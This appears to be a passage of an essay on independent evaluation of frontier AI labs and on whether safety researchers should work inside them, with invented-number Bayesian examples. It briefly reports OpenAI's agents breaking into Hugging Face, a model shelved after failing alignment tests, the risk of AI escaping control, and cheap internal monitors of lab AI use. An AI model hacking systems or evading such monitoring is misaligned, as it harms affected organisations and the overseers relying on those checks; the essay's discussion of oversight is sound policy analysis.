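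SE Gyges (2026) rejected Amodei's comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and the essay's most serious objection concerns independence. Gyges pointed to social ties between METR's staff and lab employees, and argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Bank supervisors work for the government and can help send bankers to prison, whereas METR works for nobody with power over Anthropic. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result.

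METR could adopt that suggestion without any lab's cooperation, and doing so would answer the objection better than more assurances from METR. The argument that these ties make METR's work worthless is much weaker. METR had called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate months before Gyges wrote, and in November it said publicly that Anthropic had hidden most of the best evidence. A review by accountants would still be useful, since occasional criticism doesn't rule out a milder bias.

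Gyges also argued that METR is far too small. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. The assessment inside Anthropic was also small. It took two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of work for one person. That was enough to answer one question seriously, but it would not be enough to watch everything Anthropic does, which is closer to what Amodei's proposal calls for. METR can grow, though, and its *Updates* reports that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

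The remaining objection is that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has, and a larger staff wouldn't change that. METR's evaluators know that Anthropic could ask them to leave, which a bank can't do to its supervisors. This may be the most fundamental of the problems, though Gyges considered it the least important. It explains why METR had to offer companies a silent exit in one project and worried about criticising redactions in another. An evaluator with no social ties to Anthropic would face the same pressure.

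Gyges went further and called Amodei's comparison a malicious lie, intended to sabotage regulation. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's plans. EconoTimes reported that the company planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on the role governments could play, covering who funds the evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent. A company that only wanted to avoid oversight would be unlikely to invite governments to take part. It could still hope to shape the rules in its favour, and the proposal will be better evidence of its motives than speculation.

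The comparison with banks also leaves out some weaknesses of bank supervision. American supervisors keep most of what they find confidential, so outsiders learned more about Anthropic from METR's public report, even after heavy redaction, than they normally learn about a bank from an examination. Examiners with legal power also aren't always tough. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he found that its staff deferred too much to the banks. People who work beside a company's staff every day can come to see things its way, no matter who pays them.

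### Evidence or a trusted verdict

Gyges wanted evaluators to have more independence and power, while Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wanted the public to depend less on evaluators' judgement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and labs' claims about this are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore thought that talk of auditing and verification was premature, and that outside investigators should act more like scientists by forming hypotheses about the danger, finding creative ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can.

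She expected three benefits. Labs would learn enough about one another's safety methods to try them, which is difficult now because they seldom share such details privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than lab employees from going faster, could join the debate about safety standards. The public could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator spends weeks inside a lab and publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether the investigation was thorough or friendly.

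The last benefit matters most for independence, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose two readers both think there is a 40% chance that progress at a lab has doubled. One expects the evaluator to report a doubling 80% of the time if it has happened and 30% of the time if it hasn't. If the evaluator reports a doubling, that reader should raise the estimate to 64%. The other reader is more suspicious, puts those figures at 60% and 50%, and should raise the estimate only to 44%. Unless they can see the evidence, the two readers can't resolve their disagreement about the lab without first agreeing about the evaluator.

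Having several evaluators would help somewhat. If a second evaluator, equally accurate and with errors independent of the first's, also reported a doubling, the more trusting reader's estimate would rise to about 83%. Anthropic's plan to embed people from multiple organisations is promising for this reason. The gain would be smaller if the evaluators all read the same data, came from the same social circle, or worried about losing access.

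Cotra thought METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face came quite close to her ideal. METR withheld its prompts and code but described its methods in an appendix, and she thought a careful reader could interpret the report about as well as she could. The Anthropic assessment, which METR published six weeks after her essay, fell far short of this standard. The subject had changed from an incident that was already public to the inner workings of a company's research, which probably explains the difference better than any loss of commitment to openness at METR between August and November.

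Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight. Publishing ways to speed up research could accelerate the AI race, which many safety researchers fear, whereas details about how to train a model safely could make other labs safer. Cotra accepted that investigators would have to leave out some intellectual property. Her case is therefore strong for evidence about safeguards, monitoring and past incidents, but weaker for measures of algorithmic progress. However, a lab also has a commercial reason to keep the same facts secret, so its own judgment that publication would be dangerous can't settle the matter.

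A second evaluator or a government body could read the full version and state publicly whether METR's conclusions follow from it and whether each redaction protects a real secret. Mowshowitz, who thought it was worth accepting the redactions to get the report, suggested that the US Congress subpoena the full version. Wider sharing creates a security risk, and evaluators are already targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

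### Making access a duty

Anthropic wrote that it had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A public pledge makes it more embarrassing for a lab to end evaluators' access, but the lab still can. A legal duty to give access would prevent this, but lawmakers would then have to decide what evaluators may see, who chooses and pays them, and who rules on redactions.

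Brundage has worked on these questions since leaving OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that tries to make outside audits of frontier labs normal and effective. AVERI doesn't carry out audits itself, so the people who propose the standards aren't the ones who would earn money by applying them. He has also argued that large customers, insurers and investors could demand audits before any law requires them.

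In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues define an audit as rigorous checking by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the company's safety and security claims and compares its systems and practices with relevant standards. The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show the public how much confidence an audit can support. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining one subject in depth, but its assessment was far from the highest level because METR relied on Anthropic's data and the company could narrow the scope.

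These levels would make it harder for a lab to describe a brief test as an audit. But they don't solve the problem Cotra identified, which is that an auditor can't certify a model as safe when there is no standard for safety. An auditor can still check whether a company did what it promised, such as monitoring every internal use of its models, even when nobody knows how much monitoring is enough.

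Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. A yearly legal duty would prevent a lab from cancelling all outside scrutiny after a bad report, but that duty alone wouldn't stop it from looking for a more lenient auditor the following year. The plants in Gujarat also had to obtain an audit every year, and their auditors reported false readings until Duflo and colleagues changed who chose and paid the auditors and who rechecked their work.

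By 2028 labs may also have made several more generations of models. Cotra argued that nobody can confidently limit the risk even over months, because AI might suddenly start to improve itself much faster. An annual audit could show whether a lab had followed its procedures, but it might come too late to inform a decision to train or release the next model.

A lab that signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders test a model for each serious risk, in addition to its own tests. There are two main exceptions. The lab may skip the outside tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that it has already shown to be acceptably safe. It may also skip them if it has searched early and in good faith for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk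 is acceptable. Because there are so few evaluators, labs might be able to use the second exception quite often.

The code also asks labs to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's rules. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. Labs that sign send their full reports to the EU's AI Office. They need to publish only summaries, and only when this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

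Unlike METR, the European Commission has the power under the AI Act to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and to request the access they need, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These experts would not need to keep a lab's goodwill to finish their work. They would still need the skills that METR and a few other organisations have built up through voluntary access, and many of the people who have those skills used to work at the labs.

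## How have researchers weighed leaving against staying?

A safety researcher choosing a job now can't wait to see whether a law will guarantee outsiders access. Several researchers have published their reasons for staying at a lab or joining one, and the case for doing so is clearest at labs that care little about safety.

### "Ten people on the inside"

Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops AI control techniques. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagined a lab that is in a great hurry and pays only lip service to AI risk, but where ten employees worry seriously about misaligned models. He contrasted this lab with a careful one that wants less than a 1% chance of its AI escaping in the first year of use. He thought competition would probably stop labs from being that careful, so safety researchers should plan for worse cases.

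The ten employees have little political capital. They can only do what makes it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them, so their safety measures have to meet two conditions:

- The measures must be cheap. Shlegeris sometimes imagined the ten having 3% of the company's computing power.
- Other teams must barely notice them, because managers will reverse anything that slows down someone else's work. The ten can still run something complicated if the complexity stays within their own team.

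Shlegeris thought that ten thoughtful people could still substantially reduce the risk from such a company. He also expected far more worried people to be outside the company than inside it, and wanted those outside to develop techniques that the ten could install on a small budget. His argument for staying therefore also supports having some people work outside.

The main objection in the replies came from a commenter with experience at Google, who thought that almost no useful safety measure leaves everyone else's work unaffected, since even asking another team for information takes up its time. The commenter thought the most likely exception was software that checks records of the company's own AI use after the fact. OpenAI and Anthropic now run similar monitors, though both have far more than ten safety staff.

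The same commenter thought the ten would get about 0.3% of the computing power. Ten people are 1% of a thousand researchers, and a company that doesn't value their work would give them less than their share. But the commenter believed that even 0.3% was enough for useful safety work, so the amount of computing power matters less than whether other teams cooperate.

Other replies warned that the company might stop its teams from sharing information, move its most important work to a small trusted group, or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment. Some doubted that ten ordinary safety researchers would have the political skill the plan requires. These objections make "substantially" look optimistic, but they don't show that the lab would be just as safe without them.

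### Were the people who quit protesting?

One reader asked whether the argument means that fewer safety staff should quit in protest. Shlegeris replied that he wouldn't usually say the people he had talked to had quit in protest, and that most of them had never directly criticised their old employer. They had left mainly because they found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. He usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where one more person adds much less because so many others would try to put reasonable safeguards in place.

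Others in the thread disagreed about why people had left. One thought only one or two people had quit over poor safety policies, and that none of them had seen staying as a realistic option. Another remembered about six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they announced they were leaving. A former OpenAI employee said that distrust of the leadership, but not the company's safety policies, had been a significant factor in leaving.

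These recollections could all be accurate, because people can leave for better work and still use their departure to protest. Shlegeris's advice depends on how much safety work the lab loses. If managers had already made someone's work impossible, the lab loses little when they leave. Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026 was much closer to a pure protest, but he worked on pretraining, so Anthropic lost no safety researcher.

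### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith joined the lab where Shlegeris thought an additional person would matter least, so his case for joining depends on the particular job. He went to help design Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. He thought his background suited the work, and after years of writing about AI development from a distance, he wanted to see it up close.

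He raised one serious objection to the job himself. Most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions do little to reduce that danger. He mainly answered that a model could also cause a catastrophe while following its instructions, as in the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He added that the line between obeying and disobeying is blurry, and that the document also affects other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

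Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably good for the world because a frontier lab can do some useful things that others can't, like studying alarming behaviour in its own best models and publishing the evidence. But he was wary of counting on the company to do this when it would badly hurt its business. He would also have been willing to work at a company that did harm overall if his own work there did good. He accepted that an employee normally strengthens whatever the company is doing, so he thought anyone claiming to be an exception should examine the case closely and adjust for bias.

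This is a lot to ask of someone with a conflict of interest, since the person deciding whether they are the exception would also get the job and the shares.

Carlsmith knew that working at Anthropic might change his views, and he described what could lead him to leave. Being unable to do roughly the public writing he wanted to do would be a strong reason to go. If he came to think that joining was a mistake, he hoped he would admit it and leave. He also thought Anthropic might at some point have to drop out of the AI race on its own to do the right thing, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

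Readers asked what would show that this time had come. One, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's post, quoted an interview in which Holden Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, declined to name a level of capability at which he would stop. He would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask whether a pause would persuade governments or other companies to act. This approach is sensible, but it relies on the judgement of an employee who would by then have worked at the company for years.

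Some readers were unconvinced by the whole argument. One wrote that the post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith had ignored the option of campaigning for an international treaty to restrain the labs. Another pointed out that many Anthropic employees seemed to share Carlsmith's views on the danger, yet the company's lobbying didn't reflect them. If so, one more worried employee might change little. This complaint looks weaker now that Dario Amodei has called for a slowdown, though outsiders can't tell whether staff pressure contributed.

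### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do a lot of good, gives its recommendation as "it's complicated" in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). The guidance has become more wary of the labs since its first version, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, which counted the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance and security as an advantage and warned that the jobs could be very hard to get. The August 2024 revision advises against joining mainly to change a company's culture or decisions, and warns that money and social pressure may make it harder to think objectively about risk.

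In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) explained that events since the first version had made the organisation behind the guidance more concerned about jobs at these companies. Koehler described Sam Altman's dismissal and return, and the resignations from OpenAI's superalignment team, which reportedly never got the 20% of OpenAI's computing power that it had been publicly promised.

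80,000 Hours still believes that some lab jobs in alignment, security and safe release are among the most valuable anywhere. It recommends avoiding the much larger number of jobs that mainly help a company build stronger models or sell them, unless the applicant trusts the company a great deal. It advises people who do join to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company, and enough savings to quit. It also notes that governments and third-party evaluators may be wary of hiring people who have worked at a lab, especially if they still own shares in it. Working at a lab can therefore make it harder to get the outside jobs that require impartiality.

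80,000 Hours discloses its own conflict of interest. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Karnofsky has close ties to Anthropic. Most of the criticism in its guidance concerns OpenAI, and it cites a scorecard that ranked Anthropic highest for safety. But OpenAI had given the most cause for concern that year, so this difference in treatment is weak evidence of bias.

The main guidance predates the security incidents and resignations of 2026. A newer page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, tells lab employees that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its examples include some current OpenAI employees who objected to the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments from it, and Jade Leung, a former OpenAI governance lead who left and became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI institute.

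### Would someone else do the job?

Critics of staying often say that an insider is replaceable, so the lab would be about as safe without them. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, used the same premise to argue for joining. In Halberstadt's view, refusing a job won't slow a lab down because many talented engineers want to work there. Whoever takes the job may be just as able but not care about existential risk, and would then choose research that helps release the current model over research that might work on much more capable ones.

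A commenter used this argument to support working elsewhere. If a replacement would do the job equally well, a worried researcher is free to join an organization that needs worried people, such as METR or the advocacy group Encode. However, the commenter did not think the labs had enough strong candidates to make researchers this replaceable. 80,000 Hours also doubts that employees are so replaceable, since a company usually offers the job to the person it expects to do it best. Halberstadt replied that the post was for people whose alternative is ordinary programming, and that anyone with a more useful safety job should keep it.

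A made-up example shows why both can be right. Suppose a researcher would do 10 units of useful safety work at a lab, and the replacement would do 7. Taking the job adds only 3 units. The researcher would add more by doing 5 units at a nonprofit that would otherwise leave the post empty. But if the alternative is writing software for a bank, which adds no safety work, the lab is better.

At the careless lab that Shlegeris described, managers might not replace the researcher, in which case staying would add the full 10 units. Replaceability is therefore a good reason to leave a lab with many safety staff for a strong outside job, but a poor reason to leave a lab with very few.

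### Do insiders lend the company credibility?

Carlsmith worried that people would take his move to Anthropic as a stronger endorsement of the company than he intended, and he wrote his long post partly to prevent that. But most people who hear that a respected philosopher works there will never read the post.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, raised a more serious problem in an open letter to lab employees, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He wrote that the labs' safety efforts aren't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Some critics go further and say that safety work itself speeds up the labs, because a company can't sell a model that misbehaves. Public dissent by the researchers wouldn't solve that problem, because the company would still benefit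 from their work.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests, which supports both the case for leaving and the case for staying. People who fix such faults help the next release along, but the tests stopped this release only because someone at the company ran them and managers acted on the results. Whether safety work helps overall depends on what the lab would do without it. The work speeds up the release if the lab would otherwise wait, and makes the product safer if the lab would release it anyway.

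Employees can also withdraw their credibility from a lab by leaving. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon resigned, though chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to it. Halberstadt argued that a resignation, especially one coordinated with colleagues, influences the employer and the public far more than an announcement by someone who could have joined a lab but chose not to. That is probably true, but each person can use this influence only once, and it is not a reason to join a lab.

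### Do insiders lose the will to object?

Bengio thinks people can talk themselves out of their doubts. For years he told himself that the catastrophic risks of AI were remote, because he needed to believe this to keep doing work he loved. He was a university professor at the time, so love of the work can apparently bias even a researcher who isn't paid by a lab.

He also quoted Coxon, who described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among lab staff, who accept that the race will happen and concentrate on making their own work as safe as they can. Benton's former colleagues sound similar. However worried such people are, they may have stopped expecting an objection to achieve anything.

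Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at their companies. Their status may largely explain why they can do this, since researchers whom any rival would hire tomorrow can criticise managers at little risk, unlike a junior researcher on a first contract.

Leaving a lab doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argued that the whole field of AI safety puts too much effort into cooperating with labs and too little into holding them to account publicly. He wrote that junior safety researchers hesitate to criticise labs, that some apply for fellowships mainly in the hope of a job at one, and that Coefficient Giving had never directly funded campaigns for a pause.

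Bengio has his own interest in the question, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design. His letter appealed for people to join it and similar groups. But he didn't condemn those who stay, and he acknowledged that they have vastly more information and resources than the public.

Halberstadt recommended that anyone joining a lab state their red lines in public beforehand, so that friends can hold them to account. This could help if the promise is specific. Outsiders could check a promise to resign if the lab releases a model that exceeds its own published risk limit, but a promise to resign if the lab becomes reckless would be much harder to check, because the employee's idea of recklessness may change on the job.

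### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is unsafe, and a reader hears a verdict from one of three judges. The first is a biased insider who has seen the evidence but is reluctant to call a model unsafe. The second is an honest outsider with the same access as the insider, and the third is an honest outsider with only public information.

| Judge | Says "safe" if it is safe | Says "safe" if it is unsafe | Chance of danger after "safe" | Chance of danger after "unsafe" |
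|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased insider | 99% | 50% | 11% | 93% |
| Honest outsider with access | 95% | 10% | 3% | 82% |
| Honest outsider without access | 95% | 60% | 14% | 67% |

The last two columns come from counting cases. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are unsafe and 800 are safe. The insider approves 100 of the unsafe models and 792 of the safe ones, 892 in all. So 100 of the 892 approved models, or 11%, are unsafe. The insider calls the other 108 models unsafe and is right about 100 of them, or 93%.

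Bias and ignorance do about equal damage in this example. A "safe" verdict from the biased judge or the uninformed one lowers the chance of danger only from 20% to 11% in one case and 14% in the other. Giving the honest outsider access lowers it to 3%, a far larger gain than choosing between the two flawed judges. If both flawed judges say "safe" and their errors are independent, the chance of danger is still about 7%.

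The insider's warnings also deserve much more weight than the insider's reassurances. A warning raises the estimated chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to 93%, because the insider hardly ever calls a safe model unsafe. A reassurance lowers the estimate only from 20% to 11%.

That result depends on the bias running in only one direction. If the insider raised false alarms about 5% of safe models, as the outsiders do, a warning would put the chance of danger at 71%, and at a rate of 10% it would be 56%. People who think labs exaggerate danger to advertise their products would assume an even higher rate.

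Alexander (2026) argued in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that warnings about AI are not a corporate plot, because company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies and experts without ties to the labs are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. These points are good evidence that the general warnings are sincere. They are weaker evidence that a lab is sincere when it claims a particular model is dangerously capable, since that claim might also impress customers.

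The rough tie between bias and ignorance depends on the 50% and 60% in the table. If the outsider without access approved fewer than about 48% of unsafe models, their "safe" verdict would be more reliable than the insider's. If the insider were only mildly biased and approved 15% of unsafe models, a model they called safe would have a 4% chance of being unsafe, which is nearly as good as the result for the honest outsider with access. Nobody has measured these rates for real judges, so the example can't show whether bias or ignorance is worse in practice.

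The calculation also assumes that the reader knows how biased the insider is. A reader who mistook the insider for an honest judge with access would put the chance of danger after a "safe" verdict at 3%, when it was really 11%.

### How the balance differs by kind of work

Policy advice benefits most from independence and needs the least secret information. This fits Brundage's view that policy research is better done outside labs more often than safety work is. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about policy staff at labs, whose job is partly to shape the rules for their employer and its competitors. Insiders still have some influence, as the OpenAI employees who objected to the company's political activities showed, but mostly over their own company's lobbying.

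Evaluators are best placed outside a lab, provided the lab gives them access. Someone who leaves Anthropic or OpenAI for an organisation with staff embedded in labs may now lose much less information than they would have in 2024, although few such jobs exist. An evaluator at a lab that admits no outsiders has a better case for staying, because leaving could remove one of the few people able to see a problem. This holds only as long as they remain willing to give a warning even if they would lose their job for it.

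Impartiality matters much less in technical research, so a researcher who needs full-scale training runs has good reason to be at a lab. For most other projects, the choice depends on whether an employer would allow the work and whether anyone else would do it. Irving's experience suggests that lab staff underestimate how much they could do outside.

Only a lab's own staff can put safeguards into its products and internal systems. Outsiders can invent and test a monitor, but an employee has to install it and keep it running when it annoys other teams. A researcher who does this work gives up the most by leaving and gains little from independence, since outsiders with access can check whether the monitor works. The loss from leaving is greatest at a lab with only a handful of safety staff, which is also where the researcher is likely to find the work most unpleasant.
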